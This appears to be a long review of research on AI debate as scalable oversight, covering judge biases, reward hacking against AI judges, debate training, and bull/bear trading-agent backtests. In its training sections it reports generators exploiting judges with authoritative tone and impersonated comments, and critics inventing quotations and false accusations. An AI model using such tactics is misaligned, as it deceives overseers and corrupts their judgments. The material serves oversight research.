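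A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the solutions labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Some of the verdicts counted as mistakes were therefore reasonable, because the programs followed the instructions.

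### One critique or several rounds

Rebuttals added nothing measurable to these gains. Elasky and colleagues reran the judging with only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems as it had after a full debate. For the largest Qwen pairing, the short version used about half as many tokens and had a macro-F1 of 0.846, compared with 0.833 for the full debate.

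Rebuttals can change a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate. When the small Qwen3-4B judge also read the rebuttals, it switched 104 verdicts from rejecting a solution to accepting it and 28 the other way, but its error rate barely changed.

Parrish and colleagues similarly found in their follow-up that adding counter-arguments made no difference to judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters never answer each other, and after two-turn debates.

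The human debates about hidden stories are a partial exception. In a third of the judges' mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Another round probably helps more when each turn can reveal more of the text. A bull and a bear that have read the same reports as the manager have little left to reveal after their opening statements, so defaulting to one round, as one TradingAgents adaptation does, looks reasonable. These findings all concern verdicts, and rebuttals may still be useful for training debaters.

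### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge who already holds the right opinion can give a correct verdict without learning anything from the debate, so in their 2026 experiments Carro and colleagues measured what judges believed beforehand. They chose ten scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided they were not viable.

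The researchers first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They kept the groups roughly balanced between people who held the true belief and people who held the false one. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. This design let the researchers count both the mistakes that debate corrected and those it caused.

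The two debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, wrote at the same time in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, one copy of the model argued for either the true or the false statement, and the participant could ask it questions.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Most of the improvement came from people who had started with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, who heard only one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

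Debate improved people's scores by a statistically significant amount, but they still scored not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size.

AI judges had mixed results. The table shows the accuracy of several models that judged the same debates with no belief assigned to them.

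| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

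Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so the researchers also wrote a true or false general belief into the judges' instructions. Accuracy before the debate then fell to around 50%. Debate raised it by about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but made little difference to the other three large models. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly strengthened whichever belief the judge had received. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false one, although neither change was significant on its own. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave them strong reasons to revise it, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following its instructions.

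Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it tells the judge something they don't know. The people in their experiment did not know the facts, while the models had probably learned them in training and went wrong mainly because of the assigned belief. If this is right, the people were much like a judge who has not read the story.

### Panels of several judges

To test whether a panel of people could correct a single judge's mistakes, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three participants who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident answers raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. In a separate condition, people discussed the question after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

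Panels made up of copies of one model performed poorly. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 debated, some given the true belief and some the false one. The accuracy of their majority vote was 50.5% before the debate and 53.8% after it, an inconclusive difference. When the copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Seven copies did not do reliably better than three.

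The copies tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. A developer who wants several managers to judge the bull and the bear would probably do better with different models. If the managers must be copies, collecting their verdicts separately looks safer than making them agree.

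### How far apart the judge and debaters can be

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They used four games, including debate and the party game Mafia, and measured the gap with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elasky and colleagues report that, for a gap of the same size, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, but that it succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

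This is compatible with the finding that the critic has to be better than the judge. As the gap widens, the critic can tell the judge more, but its claims become harder for the judge to check. Debate may therefore work best when the gap is intermediate. That would fit Kenton and colleagues' results and the failures of small judges such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Human judges don't fit this account as well, since they presumably knew much less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5 and still benefited. Carro and colleagues treat the idea as tentative because they did not vary the gap separately from other differences between judges.

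### A manager on the same model as the bull and the bear

A manager that runs on the debaters' model and reads the same reports has no less information or ability than they do. These experiments suggest that the debate will add little in that case, but this is an inference, because none of them involved a bull and a bear debating a share price.

The best evidence comes from a further test in which Elasky and colleagues took the transcripts from the largest Qwen pairing and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the proposer and the critic. The table gives each judge's macro-F1.

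| What the judge read | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to an inconclusive 1.9 with the simpler prompt. The stronger judge did no better than the weaker one after a debate but much better without one, apparently because it could find many of the errors that the critic had shown the weaker judge. Still, the stronger judge scored 4.6 points higher with one critique from a copy of its own model than with the solution alone. This fits the theoretical argument that a copy can help by doing a search that the judge had not done.

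A manager is likely to gain less than that. Unlike a bear, the critic in this test was free to agree. The judge could also check an objection by tracing the program line by line, which isn't possible with an objection to Halden's valuation. Another reason for caution is that Kenton and colleagues found debate can lower accuracy when the judge and debaters are the same model.

Two adaptations of TradingAgents give the debaters a cheaper model than the manager, which may make matters worse. The manager is then probably better than the bear at recognising a bad recommendation. In the similar gpt-oss pairing, the judge alone made fewer mistakes than the critic, and debate had no detectable benefit. If a developer can afford only one strong model call for the debate, these results favour using it for the bear and letting a somewhat weaker manager check the objections, provided that the manager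 actually checks them.

A manager that sees only the debate, and not the analysts' reports, has less information than the debaters, as did the judges who could not read the story. Debate may then help the manager a great deal, but only by restoring information that the developer could have supplied directly. A bear that could quote documents no other agent had read, such as Halden's contract with the water utility, would add new information.

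## Experiments on judges' biases and on training against a judge

A manager judging the debate can decide wrongly for reasons unrelated to Halden, the fictional pump maker, such as a tendency to favour whichever debater spoke last. A bias like this adds some errors when the debaters only follow prompts, but it can add many more when they train on the judge's verdicts, because they can learn to exploit it.

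### Speaking first and speaking last

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was the real culprit. In three turns, each debater described the case, made its accusation and answered the other side. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who read debates without any deliberate manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

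Differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. There were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two. Among the judges who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% in the others. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser went first in the two easiest stories.

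Six language models also judged the four unmanipulated debates, and they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 of 12 when the accuser spoke second, whereas human judges were right more often when the accuser spoke first. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to establish a preference for the second speaker, but the difference from the human judges is a reason to doubt that the first two stories were simply easier.

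In earlier experiments, AI judges also favoured the later speaker. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates between people on debate.org. In a sample balanced so that speaking last had no connection with winning, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker about 64% of the time, and GPT-4 had a similar bias. Both models also tended to pick whichever side was named second in the question. Carro and colleagues likewise found in their 2025 experiments that taking turns favoured the second debater.

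The first speaker has an advantage in some peer debates. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then voted. When the two sides had started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

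| Experiment | Who decided | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and He | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, after the debate | Last |
| Carro and colleagues | A weaker model, after the debate | Second |
| Xu and colleagues | The debaters, by vote | First |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | People, after the debate | First, but order depended on the story |

These results may be compatible, because speaking first and speaking last have different advantages. The first speaker influences what everyone else says, which matters most when the debaters themselves decide, while the last speaker makes the final argument to a separate judge without anyone answering it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that fits this explanation. It changed only the order in which debaters read views that other agents had already written, and the later views had more influence.

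The human judges don't fit as well, since they took no part in the debates. They knew each case only from what the debaters told them, so the first speaker may have set their view of what happened. A manager that has already read the analysts' reports would depend less on the bull's opening. Nobody has tested this explanation, and others are possible because the order was fixed within each story.

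The advantage of speaking first can fade in a long debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested every speaking order for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. In the early rounds, all three agents' attitudes tended to shift toward whichever partisan spoke first. After ten rounds, the closing statements were much the same regardless of who had started. A one-round debate between a bull and a bear has no later rounds in which this advantage could fade.

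These experiments don't show which side a particular manager will favour, but a developer can test this. The simplest way is to have the bull and the bear write their opening cases without seeing each other's, then show the manager the same two cases in both orders. If the verdict on Halden changes, the change in order caused it. Letting the bear open a new debate is also worth trying, but this changes the arguments as well as their order.

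### Length, style and confidence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues also rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to common weaknesses in human judgment, such as a tendency to trust longer or more technical-sounding arguments. The rewritten side was sometimes the culprit's accuser and sometimes the accuser's opponent. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Greater length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the researchers could not establish an effect for any single technique.

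The average probably overstates what such techniques would usually achieve. Before showing the altered debates to people, the researchers tested them on six language models and kept only those that swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. On the other hand, the debaters in the study could not learn from their judges, whereas debaters in training would.

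Most people did not spot the manipulation. They reported biased arguments in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones, and only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side. Those who named it correctly chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Recognising the technique may have protected them, but people who already disagreed with a debater may also have been quicker to call it biased.

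AI judges can also favour longer arguments. In early experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues struggled to tell whether a new prompt had improved a debate or just produced the longer arguments their judge preferred. If the bear writes twice as much as the bull, a manager may give it credit for the extra words. Setting the same length limit for both removes that advantage, but it can also cut short the side with more to explain.

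A judge's confidence does not reliably indicate whether the judge is right. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident about debates on which human judges were underconfident. In the detective experiment, people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Before developers let a trading system buy more shares when its manager is more confident, they should check whether the manager's confident decisions have turned out better than its hesitant ones.

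### How training can exploit a judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a score called a reward, and making the kinds of attempt that score higher more likely. For tasks without an answer key, a second model can act as judge and set the reward. In reward hacking, the model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. When a judge sets the reward, the model can do this by exploiting the judge's systematic mistakes.

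Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. At first the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, so the model's average reward is 0.75. After more training, the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 28 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.97, but still only 70 of the model's solutions are correct.

Researchers can detect this by measuring how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It falls from 0.63 to 0.14 in this example. Calculating it requires an answer key, so experimenters use tasks that have one and hide it from the judge.

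A judge's mistakes are especially easy to exploit when they recur across many questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable problems could therefore teach a model a habit that it uses on other problems too.

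### Training a generator and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this. In their debates, a generator wrote a solution, a critic responded, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both the generator and the critic, with the same weights but different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed fixed. By itself, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the generator could at the start of training, but the generator soon overtook it.

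The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Each round of training was split about evenly between solutions and critiques, and both updated the shared weights. For comparison, the researchers trained the generator without a critic, once with the judge's verdicts as the reward and once with an answer key.

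| Training | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Generator only | Judge | 72.6% |
| Generator and critic | Judge | 74.7% |
| Generator only | Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is only about 2 points, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation overstates its certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

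The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward continued to rise. The generator learned to use an authoritative tone and to insert comments written as if by another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak, so training with a critic is much safer.

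Having the judge choose between two solutions instead of assessing one did not have the same effect, and the generator exploited the judge even faster. For these problems, the judge seems to have needed the errors pointed out.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer responses and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer responses. This also harms the generator's training. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, a correct one gets almost as little reward as a wrong one, and the generator no longer learns to solve problems from it.

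Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward when it went over. This kept the two roles in balance, and the results were similar at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers expect debate training to end with the debaters exploiting the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

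Even with the limit, training did not make the critic honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution, correct or not, and by the end the critic, like the bear, almost always objected. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

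The judge was easier to mislead when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply improved its accuracy considerably, bringing it close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, replies had brought no benefit. A second round may therefore be worth running when a manager can't check the bear's objections, even though rebuttals added nothing measurable in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

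### Other attempts to train or select debaters

An earlier experiment found that training could make debaters more informative. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of Llama3-8B to argue about stories the judge could not read. At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that debater's side. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the fully trained debaters than when judging them at the start of training.

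Training a consultant to win without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate. The consultant went from persuading the judge 36% of the time to 50%, but it used fewer quotations as it improved, while the debaters nearly doubled theirs. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different one, GPT-4o. The link between success with the two judges was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

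Most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both cases rather than from the debaters answering each other. Judges were right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants' opposing cases together, and 77% after a debate. Seeing both cases may matter less in mathematics, where the judge already has the whole solution.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had a more worrying result in an experiment similar to the one at Google DeepMind. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious criticisms, and did so more as training went on. Wells and colleagues' model already solved most of the problems at the start, and they limited how long it could reason, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. The two experiments differ in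 too many ways to show why one judge was exploited less.

Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favors correct answers. Someone who needs only better solutions might accept this, but a manager that rejects 70% of good investments would be far less useful.

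Researchers at Arcadia Alignment looked at whether the critic needs to improve at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many responses and selecting those that did best with the judge. If a model writes *N* solutions and the procedure draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is

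(*k* / *N*)*ⁿ* − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)*ⁿ*.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the judge's favourite has about an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random pick. The researchers can increase the pressure on either debater by raising *n*, the number of draws, without changing the model's weights.

One experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and a weaker Qwen model as the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, and a rebuttal from the proposer helped further on both programming problems and visual puzzles. Most of the benefit came from an ordinary prompted critic, and selecting the critiques that most damaged the proposer made no clear difference to accuracy.

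That appears to conflict with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, where an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. This may be because a generator in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic misses, while selection can only choose among responses the model already gives. The main experiment at Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions, and its debaters could not reason privately before responding. The researchers regard the value of optimising the critic as unsettled.

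### What shared weights do once each role must win

The generator and the critic at Google DeepMind had the same weights, but they did not come to agree with each other. Training rewarded different behaviour in each role, and the reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions. In Ricaud and Galushko's experiment, some of the models agreed when their prompts told them to oppose, so a same-model debate can fail for lack of opposition. The Google DeepMind results suggest that sharing weights does not make this failure inevitable, and that rewarding the critic for winning can prevent it.

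The critic is rewarded only for objections the judge accepts, so the judge can hold back a more accurate critic. In a further test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained critics using an answer key. A critic rewarded for recognising wrong solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict.

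Sharing weights may have drawbacks of its own, because learning one role can interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this but take twice the memory. The researchers did not compare the two setups, so their experiment does not show whether a critic built on a different model would have done better.

A prompted bull and bear receive no such training, but a developer can create similar pressure by accident. If the developer keeps rewriting the bear's prompt until the manager sides with the bear more often, this selects for whatever persuades the manager, including length. Choosing the prompt by how well the system's decisions turn out would be safer, but share prices depend on so much else that judging this takes many decisions.

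## Backtests and live trading with debating agents

Developers usually judge a trading system by how much money it makes. Most use a backtest, which replays past prices and news, lets the system trade, and adds up what it would have earned. Systems in which a bull agent and a bear agent debate have done very well in backtests, but the published results don't show how much the debate contributed. Where researchers have compared debate with simpler ways of combining the same agents, returns differed little.

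### How trading tests measure success

A high return may come from taking large risks or from a rising market, so researchers also report other measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A portfolio that earns 12% a year when cash earns 4%, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. If $100 grows to $120 and then falls to $90, the drawdown is 25%.

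Of these measures, alpha comes closest to measuring skill. It is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from its exposure to the market and to common investment styles, such as buying fast-growing companies. If the market rises 10%, a portfolio held half in shares and half in cash would gain about 5% with no skill at choosing shares. If it gains 7%, its alpha is about 2 percentage points.

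### Two backtests of bulls and bears

Xiao and colleagues backtested TradingAgents on market data from January to March 2024. They compared it with buying and holding each share and with four rules for trading on price patterns.

| | Apple | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from buying and holding | −5.2% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Return from the best trading rule | 2.1% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| TradingAgents' return | 26.6% | 24.4% | 23.2% |
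| TradingAgents' Sharpe ratio | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| TradingAgents' maximum drawdown | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Annualised return, as reported | 30.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| Annualised return, recalculated | 157% | 139% | 130% |

The reported annualised returns are wrong. A gain of 26.62% every three months compounds to 1.2662⁴ − 1, or about 157% a year, and Xiao and colleagues' own formula gives the same answer. The figures for the other strategies have the same problem, so the error doesn't change which strategy did best.

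The Sharpe ratios are unusually high. Xiao and colleagues regard anything above 3 as excellent and acknowledge that their highest ratio exceeded their expectations. They checked the system's decisions for calculation errors and concluded that the ratio was so high because the system had few setbacks in those three months. The test description also lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but the published results cover only three other shares.

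Even if these returns are sound, they don't show that the debate helped. The trading rules use only prices, while TradingAgents also had news, company accounts and a capable language model. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a run without the bull and bear agents. A fair test would give the same analysts' reports to a manager that decides without a debate.

In *RAPTOR*, Almon, Caliboso and colleagues tested a system that debates each share in the S&P 500 and then builds a portfolio. After the bull, the bear and a risk team have argued, a "buy" raises the share's expected return by 2 percentage points a year and a "sell" lowers it by 2. A standard optimiser then decides how much of each share to hold. The portfolio gained 13.43% from January to August 2025, compared with 10.08% for the index. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.0 and its maximum drawdown was 15.3%.

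Almon and colleagues call the difference alpha, but they didn't adjust for the portfolio's exposure to the market or to styles. The optimiser may also have produced some of the gain, and they leave testing each component separately to future work. They are inconsistent about how much debating took place. In one passage they describe full debates mainly on the first day, with later trades based on those verdicts, but in another they describe new debates every trading day.

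### Debate compared with a plain average

Huang and colleagues tested debate more directly. Their agents specialised in areas such as the wider economy, company valuations or price patterns, instead of arguing assigned sides. Each agent proposed a portfolio, criticised the others' proposals and revised its own. This is peer debate, except that a judge could make the final decision. Most agents ran on GPT-5 mini.

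The main experiments used 35 scenarios set between late 2021 and 2025. In each, the agents received one quarter's data and a list of 3 to 35 shares, and the researchers measured how the chosen portfolio performed over the next quarter. The table compares three ways of combining three agents with the same roles. The consistency check made an agent redo any revision that didn't follow from its reasoning.

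| | Average of the agents' proposals | One round of debate | Debate with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the quarter | 4.63% | 4.47% | 4.31% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Maximum drawdown | 9.33% | 8.88% | 8.64% |
| Share held in cash | 7.5% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

Debate did not improve returns, but it reduced risk slightly. Huang and colleagues attribute part of that reduction to the extra cash in the debated portfolio, and cash could explain all of it. If the averaged portfolio had held as much cash, its drawdown would have been about 8.8%, so an investor could get the same protection without debate by buying a little less of everything.

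Debated portfolios also usually did worse than equal weighting, which puts the same amount into every share on the list. They beat it in 33% of 455 runs and trailed it by an average of 1.29 points. Of these runs, 245 came from a separate test of prompts. The other 210 used the 35 scenarios and trailed by 2.0 to 2.9 points a quarter. Many runs used the same shares and quarters, so they are much weaker evidence than 455 independent tests would be. The comparison also leaves out the debates in the table above, whose average return matched the 4.47% from equal weighting.

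### Better arguments without better returns

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the agents' arguments on logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and reasoning about causes. Across the 210 runs, these grades had almost no correlation with the Sharpe ratio (0.07) or the return (0.03). When a change to the debate improved the grade in a given scenario, the return was no more likely to improve.

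The correlations alone are weak evidence because the grades barely varied, with nearly all of them close to 0.84. A comparison of prompts is more informative. Detailed instructions for structuring an argument raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84, but returns did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the agents learned to write better arguments without making better predictions. They also point out that holding cash is easy to defend but rarely gives the best return.

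A good argument may also fail to affect the decision. In 17 scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one agent and GPT-5 mini as both the other agent and the judge, the most common fault was a portfolio that didn't match the agents' own reasoning, which occurred in 10 runs. In seven, agents ignored criticism or stopped revising. The financial results of this test are less reliable, because one reported return is −70.1% while the worst drawdown is 16.4%, and they can't both be true.

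### Convergence during the debate

Agents that start with different portfolios tend to finish with similar ones. Huang and colleagues found that most of this convergence happened at the first revision. In one debate with four agents and five rounds, the agents first proposed holding between 10% and 50% in cash, and by the end they all proposed between 55% and 61%. Prompts that told them to resist agreement made little difference.

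The researchers then tried to force the agents to keep disagreeing. In debates between an economy agent and a price-pattern agent, they measured how far apart the two portfolios were before and after revision. If the difference had shrunk by more than a fifth, the agents had to revise again and could change their portfolios by no more than 10%. Over the 35 scenarios, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.64. A gain that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the limit had no effect (p = 0.028). Merely reminding the agents to stay independent had no effect.

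This is the study's best evidence that convergence costs money, but it is fragile. The gain almost disappeared when the researchers added a third agent (0.04, p = 0.53). In another experiment, what appears to be the same pair of agents, run on the same scenarios with no limit, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.66. That differs from the first result without the limit by more than the gain attributed to the limit. Even with the limit, the average return was 2.62%, well below the 4.47% from equal weighting.

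The most striking results in the study come from three or fewer scenarios:

- Over three scenarios, a debate between three agents with detailed prompts had a maximum drawdown of 5.3%, compared with 9.7% for a single agent, and about twice the Sharpe ratio.
- Over two scenarios, the longer debate between four agents lost 0.27%, which the researchers take as a sign of too much convergence.
- In one scenario, a sharp market fall in early 2022, three setups that used different companies' models produced identical portfolios.

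The portfolios were identical because all three setups chose equal weighting, an obvious choice for agents that can't tell which shares will do best. They might have chosen it without any debate, so the result doesn't show that mixing models is useless. In other scenarios, the setups produced different portfolios. The choice of judge had a clearer effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, three of six runs failed because it bought a share that wasn't on the list.

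In TradingAgents, the risk agents are more likely to converge in this way than the bull and the bear, because each risk agent may change its recommended position size after hearing the others.

### Trading agents without a debate

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how hard it is for trading agents that don't debate to beat the market. It tested six models as single agents trading the stocks of 56 large American companies. The 91 runs covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Exposure to the market (beta) and to styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

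One year of trading is long enough to detect only a very large alpha, so Wang also compared each trade with buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day. On average, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill. This test did not include a debate, so it can't show whether a bear would have improved the choices, but it is a reason to require that a debating system demonstrate alpha before anyone attributes its returns to its reasoning.

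In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested a trading system by removing one specialist agent at a time and running each version 50 times. TradingAgents lacks this kind of test, but the system they tested had no debate. Its specialist agents scored large Japanese companies, and higher-level agents combined the scores. The system then bet on the highest-scoring shares and against an equal number of the lowest-scoring, which cancels out most of the market's movement.

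With 20 shares and detailed instructions, the full team had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84. Removing any one of four specialists raised it by 0.15 to 0.27, and only removing the price-pattern agent lowered it, by 0.42. With vaguer instructions, removing the news agent did the most harm. So an agent that looks useful can make the team's decisions worse, and its value depends on how the rest of the system uses its work. But all 50 repeats covered the same 27 months, so they don't show whether the pattern would hold in other periods.

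Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *QuantAgents*, found the opposite when they removed parts of their system. Its four agents cooperate in three kinds of meeting, and none has to oppose the others. In a backtest covering 2021 to 2023, the system returned nearly 300% with all three kinds of meeting, 214% to 256% with two and 149% to 194% with one. But it ran on GPT-4o, whose training data covers most of those years, and Li and colleagues accept that this may have affected the results. Each extra meeting could have given the model another chance to use what it remembered. They also report large gains in live trading, which memory can't explain, but the comparison of different numbers of meetings comes from the backtest.

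### Whether structure or the model matters more

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the only live comparison here that includes a debate. It had four agent designs, each running on five models, trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies once a day in August and September 2025. One design, TradeAgent, has researchers debate the analysts' findings, much as TradingAgents does. Another, InvestorAgent, is a single agent with a memory. The table shows the returns when each design followed the majority vote of its five models.

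| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| InvestorAgent (single agent) | 29.1% | −5.5% | −2.2% | −2.0% |
| TradeAgent (with debate) | −0.4% | 1.2% | −7.3% | −9.9% |

TradeAgent, which includes a debate, did worse than the single agent on three of the four. The debate may not be the cause, because the two designs differ in many other ways and nobody ran TradeAgent without it.

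Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design affects its returns more than its model does, but some of their evidence is suspect. One design, HedgeFundAgent, had the same return to two decimal places with all five models on each of the four assets. The researchers credit its structure for this stability, but five different models are unlikely to make the same decisions for two months. More likely, the models' answers barely affected the trades, or the results were recorded incorrectly.

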